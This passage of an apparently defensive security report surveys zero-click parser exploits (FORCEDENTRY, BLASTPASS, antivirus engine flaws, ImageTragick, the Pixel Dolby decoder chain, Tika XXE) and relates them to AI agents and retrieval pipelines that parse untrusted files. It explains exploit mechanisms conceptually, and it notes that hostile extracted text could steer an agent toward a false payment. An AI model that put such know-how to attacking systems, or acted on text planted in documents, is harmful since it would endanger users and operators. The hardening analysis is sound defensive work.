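In a decoder that works properly, this is harmless because the commands can change only the pixels of the page. The attackers needed a bug to make the commands change memory outside the page, and they found an integer overflow. Before drawing a region of text, the decoder added up the number of shapes in all the collections that the region used and stored the total in a 32-bit counter. The attackers' file made that counter overflow, so the decoder reserved too little memory.

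The program would have crashed if it had written the full list, more than 32 gigabytes, into that memory. The attackers made the writing stop early, after it had replaced the page's recorded height with a much larger number. The decoder used that height to check whether a drawing command stayed on the page, so commands could now read and change memory outside the page.

An iPhone loads its software at randomly chosen memory addresses, so the attackers couldn't put the right ones in the file in advance. Attackers who exploit a browser usually calculate them with JavaScript, but Apple's PDF parser doesn't seem to run JavaScript. The file therefore contained more than 70,000 JBIG2 commands that formed the circuits of a small computer, the best-known example of a weird machine. This computer had registers, a 64-bit adder and a comparator, and it searched memory and calculated the addresses.

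Beer and Groß call this machine computationally equivalent to JavaScript, which slightly overstates its power. The decoder goes through the file once, so the number of commands limits the number of steps, while a JavaScript program can loop indefinitely. But the attackers needed only enough arithmetic to start the second stage, which escaped from IMTranscoderAgent's sandbox. Beer and Groß showed in a follow-up that this stage used only logic errors and no memory corruption.

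### The fixes, and a year's delay elsewhere

Citizen Lab sent the files to Apple on 7 September 2021, and Apple released iOS 14.8 six days later. Apple (2021) describes the fix as improved input validation for an integer overflow. Apple also changed the route to the decoder. In iOS 15.0, released a week later, it removed the GIF step from IMTranscoderAgent, so GIF decoding now happens entirely in BlastDoor. For phones still on iOS 14, an October update restricted the formats that IMTranscoderAgent could open. These two changes probably matter more than the bug fix because they also reduce exposure to undiscovered decoder flaws. iOS 15.1 then limited the system features that the second stage had abused.

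Other software with code from the same source took longer to fix. Xpdf fixed a related overflow in April 2022, and Poppler, a PDF library that also descends from Xpdf, fixed it in September 2022, almost a year after Apple. Manion (2022), in *JBIG2 integer overflow fixed in Xpdf 4.04, Poppler 22.09.0*, notes that many packages depend on the two and that finding the affected components took some time. The risk to language-model applications that use Poppler was smaller than the risk to the iPhone, or at least less certain. Manion says the bug readily crashes the software, but exploiting it to run code isn't straightforward and depends heavily on how a program uses the library.

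### BLASTPASS and the libwebp flaw

Two years later Citizen Lab found another attack of this type on the phone of an employee of a Washington-based civil society organisation. Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (2023) again attributes the attack to NSO and says it worked on the latest version of iOS without any action by the victim. The attackers sent a pass for Apple's Wallet app, the kind of file that normally holds a boarding card or a ticket.

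A pass is a ZIP archive with images inside. In *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025), Beer found that the image called logo.png was really in WebP, a format Google introduced in 2010. WebP was not among the formats Groß listed in 2020, so Apple had added another decoder to ImageIO after that warning.

The flaw was in WebP's use of Huffman coding, which saves space by giving common values short codes and rare values long ones. With three values, the codes could be 0, 10 and 11. The file stores only their lengths, here 1, 2 and 2, and the decoder works out the codes and builds a lookup table. Not every list of lengths makes sense. A code of length n uses up 1/2^n of all possible bit sequences, so for a complete code the shares must add up to one:

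1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.

Code lengths of 1, 2 and 3 bits cover only 7/8 of the possible bit sequences, which leaves some sequences without a meaning. Google's WebP library, libwebp, checked for invalid codes only after building the table. It reserved enough memory for the largest table that a valid code could produce, but an invalid code could need more. The decoder therefore wrote past the end of the buffer before it detected the invalid code and stopped. This violates LangSec's rule of recognising all input before processing it. The repaired library first works through each table without writing anything, and rejects invalid codes before building the table.

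Google's fuzzing service had tested this part of libwebp extensively but missed the flaw, according to Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*. The overflow required such a rare combination of tables that random changes to a file were very unlikely to produce it. Isosceles suspects that whoever found the flaw did so by reading the code.

Unlike FORCEDENTRY, the attack didn't build a computer out of image commands. About one kilobyte of the 5.5-megabyte WebP file triggered the overflow. Nearly all the rest was in a metadata field meant for camera manufacturers' notes. When another Apple parser read that field, it arranged the program's memory so that a very small overwrite was enough to take control. The attackers also knew the phone's memory addresses in advance. Beer's working theory is that they got them through HomeKit, Apple's system for smart-home devices.

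In the crash logs and samples that Beer studied first, the phone decoded the image inside BlastDoor, and the attackers took over the sandboxed process itself. Isosceles had assumed that the Wallet pass bypassed BlastDoor, as the GIF trick did. Writing BlastDoor in Swift didn't prevent the attack because the image decoder it called was in C. The attackers would then have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox. Beer thinks an encrypted part of the attack contained one, but he could not decrypt it. Later logs suggest that attempts made two months after Apple's fix used a second route to the same decoder, outside BlastDoor.

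The sandbox made the attack longer but left the decoder exposed. Beer concludes that isolating processes offers only limited protection, and that reducing the amount of code a stranger can reach should be a top priority.

The flaw also affected far more than iPhones, because browsers, email clients, chat apps and operating systems shared libwebp. The first announcements obscured this, since Apple described a problem in ImageIO and Google described one in Chrome. *Uncovering the Hidden WebP vulnerability*, by Geiger and Lesiński, describes how engineers at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found an unreleased patch in the library's public code and applied it themselves. *WebP Vulnerability CVE 2023 4863*, an Irish government advisory from the NCSC, warned that any application using libwebp up to version 1.3.1 was affected. Snyk, a security company, lists Pillow, a Python image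 library that agents often use, among the affected software.

Updating the operating system may not fix the copy of such a library that Python code uses. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) describes how packaging tools copy C libraries from the build machine into the Python package. A company can therefore install the repaired library on its server while an agent's Python code still loads an old copy. The study found hundreds of packages containing vulnerable libraries.

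### Formats that nobody asked for

None of these attacks involved an AI agent, and both iPhone attacks were expensive exploits used against particular people. Geiger and Lesiński found no sign in Cloudflare's logs that anyone had tried to exploit the WebP flaw against the company. But the conditions that made the attacks possible are common in software that reads files for agents.

A general-purpose library makes every format it supports available by default. Hardly anyone sends JBIG2 scans in a chat, but iMessage exposed the JBIG2 decoder through a feature meant to make GIFs loop. A developer who adds image support to an agent may likewise intend to accept only photographs and screenshots but end up accepting anything the library can open. Groß's advice to allow only a handful of formats would have kept attackers from reaching the PDF parser, but not necessarily the WebP decoder, since WebP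 is now common enough to be on many such lists.

Detecting a file's format from its content is harder to judge, because it helps when the extension is wrong and trusting the name instead would be no safer. The danger came from using the name for one decision and the content for another. Software that expects a GIF can avoid guessing by calling the GIF decoder directly and rejecting the file if decoding fails.

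The phones also opened the files automatically, to show a thumbnail, repeat an animation or preview a pass, so advice not to open attachments from strangers was useless. Apple and Citizen Lab say that Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting that gives up some features for security, blocks BLASTPASS. An agent that has to read incoming attachments can't stop opening them, but its operator can choose which decoders are installed on the machine that opens them.

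## Antivirus engines: earlier software that opened every file automatically

Antivirus engines are probably the older software most similar to an agent that handles incoming files. They open almost every file that reaches a computer, including email attachments, downloads and the browser's temporary copies of web pages, without the user clicking on anything. They also have to process any format that malware might arrive in, and they normally run with more rights than the user.

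Antivirus engines need to handle many formats because they look for the byte patterns of known malware, and compression changes those bytes. Archives compress files, and packers compress programs and make them unpack themselves when they start. Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero, who has examined several of these engines, reports that vendors write a dedicated unpacker for each common packer and rely on an emulator for the rest (Ormandy, 2016). The emulator simulates a processor and runs part of the suspicious program so that it unpacks itself. Ormandy considers both methods hugely complicated and very hard to make safe.

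### Sophos: old formats and slow repairs

Ormandy first took apart the engine of Sophos, a British antivirus company. In *Sophail* (2011), he reported that it contained an emulator, a JavaScript interpreter and "hundreds of decompression codecs and unpackers". The interpreter came from an abandoned open-source project. The engine supported packers dating from 1989 to 2002, and some unpackers worked with only one old version of a packer. Ormandy often had to try dozens of versions from shareware archives before he found one whose output the engine could unpack. Such code is of little use against current malware, but an attacker can still reach it by sending a file.

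Ormandy's second *Sophail* paper, from November 2012, turned this observation into working attacks. CERT/CC's *Sophos Antivirus contains multiple vulnerabilities* (2012) lists flaws in the code for Visual Basic programs, RAR and CAB archives, and encrypted PDFs. The Visual Basic parser checked for integer overflow only after it had happened. The CAB parser allocated 32,768 bytes for a block whose size field allowed up to 65,535. The PDF code allocated 5 bytes for an encryption key but let the file specify a longer one. Since the engine couldn't prompt for a password, it could decrypt only PDFs with an empty password, and Ormandy doubted that this code had ever decrypted a document.

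Sophos intercepted file operations throughout the system and passed them to a privileged scanning process. On a Mac, that process ran as root, the account with full control of the machine. Ormandy's demonstration took over the process with an email that the recipient didn't have to open. Sophos also shipped a component meant to stop memory-corruption attacks, which loaded at a fixed address in most Windows programs. Attackers could use the code at that address to get around Windows' randomisation of memory addresses, so the component made other software easier to attack.

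Sophos took months to fix the flaws. It first estimated six months for one in the update service and then agreed to two, although the repair was a change to a directory's permissions. Ormandy reported the remaining flaws in September 2012, but Sophos didn't have the staff to fix them all in one release and asked him to pick the most serious. In early November, New Zealand's NCSC (2012) told users that Sophos had patched some of them and would start releasing the other patches on 28 November. Ormandy is a harsh critic, but Sophos reproduced the flaws he reported, and he accepted that its engineers meant well.

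### Symantec: an unpacker in the Windows kernel

Four years later Ormandy found much the same problems in Symantec's software, which ran with even higher privileges. On Windows, it ran its unpackers in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a memory error can give an attacker control of the whole machine. On Linux and Macs, the unpackers ran as root.

One flaw was in the unpacker for ASPack, a commercial packer. The unpacker used one size field in the packed program's header to reserve memory and another to copy data, without checking that the data would fit. A full recogniser would have compared the two fields before copying. As with Sophos, sending an email or a link was enough to exploit the flaw, and the recipient didn't need to open the file.

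The engine also had a flaw in its code for opening PowerPoint files. The vulnerable code ran only during the engine's most thorough checks. By default, the engine automatically selected which files received these checks, and Ormandy found ordinary PowerPoint files that triggered them. A sender could therefore influence which code examined a file, even if the administrator had never turned on the most thorough checks.

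Symantec's engine used open-source code to unpack RAR and Microsoft archives, and the company hadn't updated that code for at least seven years. Dozens of publicly known vulnerabilities in the code affected Symantec's products.

Symantec (2016) fixed the kernel flaw in May through LiveUpdate, its automatic update service. In June it listed seven more flaws in the component that opens archives, emails and other containers. Norton's consumer products mostly updated themselves, but administrators had to patch many business products by hand, including those that scan mail on Exchange servers. US-CERT's *Symantec and Norton Security Products Contain Critical Vulnerabilities* (2016) counted 24 affected products and reported no evidence of real attacks.

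Symantec said a successful attack would usually cause a crash, but conceded that an attacker might run code. Ormandy's assessment deserves more weight because he had an exploit for the PowerPoint flaw that he called completely reliable in the default configuration.

### Microsoft: a script interpreter with full rights

In 2017 Ormandy and his colleague Natalie Silvanovich reported a flaw in the engine behind Windows Defender, the antivirus software that comes with Windows. According to the Project Zero report, which Exploit-DB reproduces, the engine ran without a sandbox as SYSTEM, the most powerful ordinary Windows account. It inspected all file activity and identified a file's format by its content rather than its name.

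The engine contained its own JavaScript interpreter, which ran anything that looked like JavaScript to see what it did. When a script produced an error, one function treated the error's message as text without checking its type. The message could be any type of value, so the engine could treat a number from the script as a memory address, a mistake called type confusion.

Microsoft (2017) confirmed that scanning a crafted file was enough to give an attacker control of the system. The file could arrive by email, through a website, or as an upload to a server that hosts users' files, where the engine would scan it. Filtering such files out of network traffic wasn't practical. The engine unpacked archives nested to any depth, including those in obscure formats such as ZOO from the Amiga, so a filter would have needed nearly the same parsers.

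Microsoft repaired its engine much faster than Sophos did. A debugging log in the Project Zero report is dated 5 May 2017, and Microsoft announced the repaired engine on 8 May. Defender updates its engine along with its malware definitions, so most machines would receive the new version within 48 hours.

### Splitting Defender in two

Even if Microsoft repaired one parser flaw quickly, an attacker who exploited the next one could still take full control of the machine. Trail of Bits' *Microsoft didn’t sandbox Windows Defender, so I did* (August 2017) describes how an engineer put Defender into a sandbox as a proof of concept. Microsoft announced its own sandbox for Defender in October 2018 and acknowledged that researchers inside and outside the company had found ways to run code through Defender's content parsers.

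Microsoft divided the engine into two processes. The original process keeps its high privileges so that it can inspect the whole system. A second process with few privileges scans untrusted content and unpacks archives. As with BlastDoor, an attacker who takes over the second process still has to escape its sandbox.

Sandboxing Defender was hard mainly because it often inspects a file while another program is waiting to use it. Every exchange between the processes adds delay, and copying whole files into the sandbox would have been slow, so Microsoft lets the sandboxed process request only the parts of a file it needs. A direct handle to the file would have avoided copying, but often there was no handle Microsoft could share without granting significant privileges. Both processes also needed the malware definitions, which they now share through read-only memory. Microsoft also had to make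 sure that the sandboxed process couldn't trigger scans of its own and that the two processes couldn't wait for each other forever.

Disinfection, in which Defender tries to restore a program's original contents, stayed in the privileged process. If the sandboxed process did this, a file that had taken over that process could change the program in other ways.

The split doesn't make the scan result trustworthy. The sandboxed process examines the content, so an attacker who controls that process could presumably make it report a hostile file as clean.

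The sandbox also has to be running. Microsoft's current documentation describes a machine-wide setting that turns it on. When it is off, the engine scans files in the privileged process, as it did in 2017.

In 2018 Microsoft said it hadn't seen attackers target Defender in practice. In January 2021 it fixed another memory-corruption flaw in Defender, which attackers were already exploiting, according to CERT-EU's *Microsoft Defender Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2021). Stone, in *CVE-2021-1647*, places the flaw in the code that unpacks programs.

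Defender's privileges have remained a target in 2026. WinFuture's *RoguePlanet* (2026) reported in July that Microsoft had patched a flaw that could give attackers SYSTEM rights. *Microsoft Confirms ShieldBreak Defender Flaw* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that Microsoft confirmed another in August. *New 'ShieldCrash' Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender* (Arghire, 2026) described an exploit that worked on machines with the September updates. These are privilege-escalation flaws, which give more rights to someone who can already run code on the machine. They are less alarming than a flaw that an email can trigger, and a sandbox around the parsers wouldn't necessarily prevent them.

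### ImageTragick: when a converter calls other programs

Web servers also open files from strangers. Sites that accept profile pictures usually have to resize them, and many used ImageMagick, an open-source image converter.

ImageMagick uses outside programs, called delegates, to handle some formats. For each delegate, a configuration file contains a command with gaps for details such as the file name. ImageMagick fills the gaps and has the operating system run the result. The ImageTragick disclosure in 2016 showed that ImageMagick didn't filter those details properly, so a crafted image could add its own command, which the server ran with the rights of the application converting the image.

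ImageMagick had related flaws because it accepted commands inside image files. According to a notice reproduced in Vumetric's *CVE-2016-3714*, a crafted image could make the server read, move or delete its files, or send web requests. As in the pandoc example, none of these flaws involved memory corruption.

The first fix, released on 30 April 2016, seems to have been incomplete. GCVE's *GSD-2016-3714* lists 6.9.3-10 and 7.0.1-1 as the first versions without the command flaw. Red Hat's *CVE-2016-3715* recommended a policy file that disabled 12 commands in images, including those that fetched web addresses. Most sites would hardly have been affected, because processing a profile picture doesn't require fetching a web page.

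An agent that puts a file name or a phrase from a document into a shell command does something similar to an ImageMagick delegate. ImageMagick's developers knew where the placeholders in their commands were and could filter what went into them, but when a model writes the whole command, no fixed template separates the trusted part from the part that came from the file.

### How far the comparison holds for agents

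Like an antivirus engine on a mail server, the invoice agent from the first section starts work when an email arrives, so the sender decides when the parser runs. Both also support many formats, although an antivirus vendor has a better reason to. Malware can hide in any format the engine can't open, so dropping support for one may let malware through. An invoice agent can refuse most formats without that risk.

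Antivirus engines and agents' parsers differ more in their privileges. An agent's parser rarely runs as SYSTEM, let alone in the kernel, although an employee's rights are often enough for an attacker. The antivirus engine needed some of its privileges to inspect the machine, whereas a program that extracts text from an invoice needs only to read one file and return its text.

An agent's parser should be easier to isolate than Defender's, because no other program is waiting for the agent to approve a file operation and a language model often takes seconds to respond anyway. The agent can copy a whole file into a sandbox and start a new process to parse it. Microsoft's concerns about delay and shared handles mostly don't apply.

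Antivirus software can be easier to update than an agent's parsers. Microsoft could send one repaired engine to most Defender users within two days, whereas an agent's parsers usually come from several projects, and no single supplier updates them all. But having a single supplier doesn't guarantee prompt updates, as the seven-year-old code at Symantec shows.

Agents also differ from antivirus engines in which parsers they can use. Defender identified a file's type and Symantec's engine adjusted its checks to the file, but both used only code that the vendor had selected and shipped. An agent with a shell isn't limited to a vendor's selection, so its operator has to count every installed parser as part of the attack surface.

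Putting an antivirus scanner in front of the agent only partly solves these problems. The scanner may catch known malware, but it adds another set of parsers that an attacker can exploit, and they may read the file differently from the agent's own parsers. It also checks for malicious code, so an ordinary sentence with a false bank account number will normally pass.

The two kinds of software differ most in how they use a document's text. An antivirus engine examines the text for signs of malware and doesn't need to follow instructions in it, whereas an agent reads the text to decide what to do next. Microsoft could keep disinfection out of the process that examined the file, so that a hostile file couldn't control the repair. An agent's developer can put the PDF parser in a sandbox, but the extracted text still goes to the model that requests the payment.

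## Automatic transcription on Android: the Dolby decoder flaw

After the Stagefright flaws of 2015, Google moved Android's media parsers into sandboxes. Ten years later, an AI feature in its texting app, Google Messages, gave strangers a new way to reach those parsers. To transcribe incoming audio messages, the app decodes them before the recipient opens them.

In January 2026 Google Project Zero published a zero-click attack on the Pixel 9 that used this route. By exploiting only two software flaws, an audio message could give the sender control of the phone's kernel. The attack did not involve the AI model that transcribes speech. Phone makers and other researchers had doubted that anyone but the best-funded attackers could still do this to a modern Android phone, so the team built the attack to find out.

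### Every decoder on the phone

Google Project Zero found that Google Messages decoded incoming audio with any decoder installed on the phone. On the Pixel 9, a second Google process did the same, apparently to make messages searchable, though the researchers weren't sure.

One of the installed decoders was the Dolby Unified Decoder, which most manufacturers add to their Android phones. It handles Dolby Digital and Dolby Digital Plus, formats used mostly for films and television. Android phones have no encoder for either format, so owners can't record voice messages in them, and real messages hardly ever use them. Attackers could still reach the decoder through automatic transcription, much as they could reach a decoder for scanned pages through iMessage's GIF feature.

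Any feature that processes a message before its recipient opens it enlarges the zero-click attack surface, whether or not it uses AI. But AI features give phone makers many more reasons to add such processing. Search and transcription work best when the software has already decoded everything, and few people would want to wait for a transcript. Google Project Zero accepts that the benefit can justify the risk, but objects that vendors often enlarge the attack surface without noticing.

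### The two flaws

The flaw in the Dolby decoder, CVE-2025-54957, is an integer overflow. A Dolby Digital Plus file can contain blocks of metadata alongside the audio, and each block specifies its own length. If that length is very large, the calculation of how much memory to reserve overflows, as it did for the 32,768-pixel image in the first section, and the decoder writes past the end of the memory it reserved.

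The format's specification doesn't limit the length. Dolby (2025) describes files that trigger the flaw as manually edited but "valid", so a recogniser that enforced only the specification would have accepted them. Dolby also says its own authoring tools can't create such files, but an attacker doesn't have to use those tools.

An attacker who took over the decoder was still inside a sandbox. The team escaped the sandbox through CVE-2025-36934, a flaw in the BigWave hardware driver, which the sandboxed process could reach. On some other platforms, an attacker needs a longer chain of flaws to get from a decoder to the kernel. Google Project Zero takes the short chain as a sign that Android's media decoders still have too many privileges.

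### How much work the attack took

Ivan Fratric found the decoder flaw in less than two days, during a week that the whole team spent on the Dolby library. He was helped by the team's earlier preparation, roughly three weeks of studying how data enters the decoder and setting up debugging tools. Seth Jenkins found the driver flaw in less than one day, helped by a driver analysis tool that had taken roughly four weeks to develop. Exploiting the decoder flaw took about eight person-weeks, and a basic exploit for the driver flaw took three weeks.

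That adds up to a little over 18 weeks, although the total mixes calendar time with person-weeks and leaves out the other audio decoders that the team examined first, with mixed results. The team includes some of the most experienced people in the field, and Google Project Zero calls the Dolby flaw exceptionally good from an attacker's point of view, so the figures are little guide to what an ordinary criminal could do. But a company that sells spyware to governments can easily afford 18 weeks of skilled work, and much of the preparation is reusable.

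Google fuzzes many of Android's media decoders, but as far as the researchers know, its fuzzing for Pixel phones didn't cover the Dolby decoder. Dolby supplies the decoder to most manufacturers as compiled code. The researchers doubt that fuzzing would have found this flaw.

### A disagreement about severity

Dolby rated the flaw Medium, with a score of 6.7 out of 10. It said in its advisory that the risk might be higher on Pixel phones if someone combined the flaw with other known Pixel flaws, and that other Android devices could be at similar risk. It called the risk of malicious use low for other kinds of device, where it said the usual result was a crash or restart of the media player.

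Google Project Zero replied that the flaw lets an attacker run code without any other flaw. Attackers do need a second flaw to leave the sandbox, but that is true of almost every modern attack, and the researchers knew of no other vendor that described a flaw this way. They also objected to the remark about crashes. Even the worst memory-corruption flaws usually just cause a crash, so most security teams rate a flaw by the most an attacker could achieve with it.

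On phones, Google Project Zero clearly has the better argument. It had a working exploit, it had told Dolby from the start that the flaw was highly exploitable, and Dolby's own advisory lists the impact as "Code Execution". Dolby's view is more reasonable for a smart television that plays sound only from a few streaming services. The researchers agree that the risk is lower there, but they think Dolby should have given manufacturers the facts and let them judge.

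Other organisations also disagreed about the flaw's severity. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning* (2025) gives 7.0, a score for a flaw that requires user action, although the same page lists Android as zero-click. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54957* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, gives 9.8. Samsung rated the flaw Critical, while Android first rated it Moderate. Google (2026) then listed it as Critical in the Android bulletin of 5 January and said that the assessment came directly from Dolby, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Dolby's advisory.

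Android first rated the decoder flaw Moderate because Google's *Security updates and resources* gave that rating to remote code execution in a "constrained context", meaning a process with minimal permissions, such as a sandboxed decoder. The driver flaw, which allowed an escape from the sandbox, also started as Moderate, apparently because an attacker first had to control a process that could reach the driver. Each rating is defensible on its own, but the two flaws together made a complete zero-click attack, and neither was initially rated as urgent.

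### 139 days to the first Android patch

Dolby's fix had to go through phone makers to reach their customers. By Google Project Zero's count, 139 days passed before any Android phone got a patch. Pixel phones got one 54 days later, on 5 January 2026, when the flaw had been public for 82 days.

Sources disagree about when Pixel phones were patched. Google (2025) listed both flaws as fixed in its Pixel bulletin of 2 December. SecurityWeek and GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android that runs on Pixels, also reported that the December update contained the Dolby patch. However, a later Google Project Zero (2026) post about the Pixel 10 counts phones at the December patch level as vulnerable. If Google's bulletin is right, the flaw was public and unpatched on Pixels for about seven weeks instead of nearly twelve.

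| Date | Event | Days since report |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2025 | Researchers report the flaw to Dolby | 0 |
| 18 September 2025 | First fixes reach ChromeOS | 84 |
| 8 October 2025 | Pixel team receives Dolby's patch, by its own account | 104 |
| 15 October 2025 | Researchers publish the flaw | 111 |
| 12 November 2025 | Samsung patches its phones | 139 |
| 2 December 2025 | Pixel bulletin lists the flaw as fixed | 159 |
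| 5 January 2026 | Pixel patch, by the researchers' account | 193 |

Whichever date is used, Google had no patch to install for more than half of the wait, and then took between 55 and 89 days to deliver one. Google can update some Android libraries through its app store without waiting for manufacturers and mobile networks, but not the Dolby decoder, which isn't part of Android itself. Owners of other brands of device had to wait for their manufacturer, and some manufacturers are slow to provide security updates or don't provide them.

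### Defences that delayed the attack and one that stopped it

Because the researchers built the whole attack, they could estimate how much work each defence caused them or would have caused them.

Programs use system calls to ask the kernel for services, such as opening a file. Android's public source code includes a filter that allows a media decoder only the system calls it needs. Samsung's S24 enforces this filter, but Google's own Pixel 9 didn't have it. Google Project Zero estimates that the filter would have added at least a person-month to the attacker's work. It wouldn't have prevented the attack, because decoders need every system call that the driver exploit used. The omission shows that vendors should test whether their defences are present in each release.

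Randomised memory addresses worked well in the decoder's process and were the hardest obstacle to the attack. In the kernel, they were ineffective on Pixel phones because of a problem known since 2016, which Android and Linux developers had chosen not to prioritise. Effective randomisation there would have added about six weeks of work, and the researchers say they might then have dropped the driver flaw.

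Apple's devices contain the same Dolby decoder, but the team hasn't managed to exploit the flaw on a Mac or an iPhone. The compiler automatically added bounds checks to the version on those devices. Whenever the program writes to an array, these checks confirm that the position lies inside it, even if the array is only one part of a larger structure. The decoder reserves a few large blocks of memory and divides them up itself. The faulty write runs from one part of a block into the next, so a check on only the block's outer edge would miss it.

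SecurityWeek reported that the researchers had still caused crashes on a MacBook Air and an iPhone 17 Pro. Those crashes probably happened because the checks stop the program before it can corrupt memory. This evidence comes from one team and one flaw, but it is unusually direct, since the same mistake gave an attacker control on one platform and not on the other. The checks slow a program down, and Google Project Zero suggests that vendors who can't accept this on customers' phones should at least turn the checks on during testing.

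With memory tagging, the processor labels each allocated block of memory with a small tag, puts the same tag on pointers to that block, and raises an error when the two don't match. The Dolby decoder divides up its own blocks, so the parts of a block share a tag, and tagging wouldn't have stopped this flaw. Tagging all memory without adding bounds checks would therefore have left the decoder exploitable, though it might have kept the attacker from getting further by stopping a kernel flaw like the one in BigWave.

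Pixel phones have had the hardware for tagging since the Pixel 8 in 2023, but Google has never turned it on by default. Google's page for app developers, *Arm Memory Tagging Extension (MTE)*, warns that turning it on manually may reduce a device's performance or stability. Apple's version, by contrast, is always on in the iPhone 17 and covers the kernel and much of the rest of the system, according to GrapheneOS in *Pixel 11 doesn't yet meet the GrapheneOS security standards*. GrapheneOS is not a neutral judge of Google, but it uses tagging throughout its own system on the same Pixel hardware, so the compatibility problems seem manageable.

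### What Google has changed

Google told the researchers that it had revised its severity rules and would rate future flaws of the Dolby type Critical.

The next driver flaw was also handled better. For their follow-up on the Pixel 10, the researchers adapted the Dolby exploit without much trouble, but instead of the BigWave driver, the phone has a new one, by the same developers, for a chip that speeds up video decoding. The researchers found another serious flaw after reading its code for two hours. The driver didn't limit how much shared memory a program could request, which exposed the kernel. They reported the flaw in November 2025, Google rated it High, and a patch came out after 71 days. Google Project Zero notes that this was the first Android driver flaw reported by the post's author to be patched within 90 days.

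Faster patching is an improvement, but finding such an obvious flaw five months after the BigWave report suggests that nobody had checked the developers' other drivers. It is also odd that a process decoding Dolby sound could reach a driver for video hardware. A separate sandbox for audio decoders presumably wouldn't need access to that driver.

Progress on memory tagging has been slower. The Pixel 11 went on sale in August 2026 without support for it, and the December 2026 update enabled it. GrapheneOS had suspected, apparently wrongly, that Google had removed the hardware to save money. *Pixel 11 gains the missing security feature that held back GrapheneOS support* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google's own system still uses tagging only for a small part of Android, and only for people who turn on Advanced Protection Mode.

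### Fewer formats before the user taps

None of these changes reduces the number of decoders a stranger can reach. Google Project Zero recommends removing the Dolby decoder and other rarely used ones from automatic processing, but did not mention such a change in its May 2026 follow-up. Google Messages could automatically transcribe only the few formats that voice messages normally use, and decode other files only when the recipient plays them.

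Users would lose almost nothing, since phones don't record in the excluded formats. A flaw in the Dolby decoder would still be dangerous, but an attacker would have to persuade someone to play the audio. Flaws in the common decoders would remain zero-click, so those decoders most need bounds checks and a tight sandbox.

The same rule applies to an agent that transcribes customers' voice messages. Its operator has to recheck which decoders are reachable whenever someone adds a feature that reads incoming files, because on Android a change in a different program made the Dolby decoder a zero-click target.

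## Document converters that feed language models: Tika, Docling, Unstructured and pdfminer.six

Companies that want a language model to answer questions from their own files parse those files before anyone asks about them, much as Google Messages decodes audio before anyone asks to hear it so that a transcript is ready. They use an extractor, a parser that turns a document into text for the model.

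*DESTRUCTURED* (Attias, 2026) describes the usual steps. Software extracts the text of a PDF, an email or a slide deck, splits it into short passages, and converts each passage into a form that a database can search by meaning. When somebody asks a question, the system finds the most relevant passages and gives them to the model, which engineers call retrieval. The parsing happens when the document arrives, perhaps weeks before anyone asks about it. An agent can also call an extractor as a tool when it needs to read a file, and IBM offers a hosted extractor for this.

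IBM's service runs on Docling, an open-source toolkit from IBM Research. Apache Tika is an older Java library that parses many formats. Unstructured is a company whose main product is an open-source Python library, and pdfminer.six is a community-maintained Python library that reads only PDFs. Between August 2025 and February 2026, a serious flaw became public in each of the four. Exploiting these flaws doesn't require memory corruption, so writing the libraries in memory-safe languages didn't prevent them.

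### How an extractor gets into a product

The developer of an AI product often doesn't choose its extractor. LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting language models to data, includes a component that calls Docling (LlamaIndex, *Docling*). According to Attias, LlamaIndex and a similar framework, LangChain, also wrap Unstructured, and the chat interface Open WebUI uses Unstructured by default. Unstructured depends on pdfminer.six, so a company that installs a chat interface may be running pdfminer.six without knowing it.

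Here pdfminer.six is an indirect dependency, a package the program needs even though the company's own code never mentions it. Each layer also tends to accept whatever formats the layer below supports. According to Docling's *document_converter*, the converter accepts every format Docling can read unless the developer lists the allowed ones. Docling's *input formats* describes Docling Graph, a tool built on Docling that sends it any file or web address without first checking the extension.

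### Versions, scores and fixes

The scores below come from the official vulnerability records and follow CVSS, a standard formula that runs from 0 to 10.

| Library | Type of error | Affected versions | Score | Fixed in | Exploitation status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tika (tika-core) | XML external entity | 1.13 to 3.2.1 | 8.4 | 3.2.2 | Proof of concept |
| Docling (docling-core) | Unsafe deserialisation | 2.21.0 to before 2.48.4 | 8.1 | 2.48.4 | None |
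| Unstructured | Path traversal | Before 0.18.18 | 9.8 | 0.18.18 | None |
| pdfminer.six | Unsafe deserialisation | Before 20251107 | 8.6 | 20251107, but incompletely | Proof of concept |

The last column gives assessments that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, made between November 2025 and February 2026, so it doesn't rule out later attacks. "Proof of concept" means that a demonstration exists, not that anyone has attacked a real victim. For Tika, NVD's *CVE-2025-66516 Detail*, a US government database page last modified in June 2026, carries no notice of known exploitation.

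### Tika: a form that refers to other files

A PDF can contain a form in XFA, an XML-based format. XML lets an author define an entity, a short name that the parser replaces with a longer text wherever it occurs. The definition of an external entity points to a file or web address, and the parser fetches the contents from there. This is useful for assembling a long manual from separate chapter files, provided that whoever runs the parser trusts the author.

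Tika followed such references in forms from untrusted sources. In August 2025, Allison (2025) warned on behalf of Apache in *CVE-2025-54988* that a crafted form could let an attacker read sensitive data or make the server send requests to internal systems or outside servers. Amazon researchers Paras Jain and Yakov Shafranovich had reported the flaw. As with pandoc's handling of embedded web pages, the attacker uses a feature that works as designed.

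Böck (2025), in *Re*, a reply to that advisory, puts most of the blame on Java's standard library and the XML specification. External entities are a well-known problem that the specification has left in place. Nearly all XML libraries now have safe defaults, but Java's standard library does not. Böck is right that some programmers will always forget to turn off a dangerous default. But Tika's main purpose is to open untrusted documents, so its developers had more reason than most to check.

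The first advisory also misdirected some users by listing only Tika's PDF module as affected. The hostile form entered through that module, but the flaw and its fix were in tika-core, which all the modules share. A company that upgraded only the PDF module was still vulnerable and had good reason to believe it wasn't. *CVE-2025-66516* (Allison, 2025) corrected this on 4 December, 106 days after the first advisory. It added that in the old 1.x releases the PDF parser was in a module with a different name, which the first advisory had left out, so anyone who searched an old installation for the module named in August would not have found it.

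The published scores for this flaw range from 8.4 to 10. MITRE's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025) gives Apache's score of 8.4, which is based on an attacker who is local to the machine. Tenable's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025) gives 9.8, based on an attacker coming over the network, which is a better description if an agent opens email attachments. However, even 8.4 looks high for the attack Allison describes, which involves only reading data and sending requests, because Apache's score also assumes that the attacker can seriously damage data and disrupt the service.

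### Docling: which inputs reached the YAML loader

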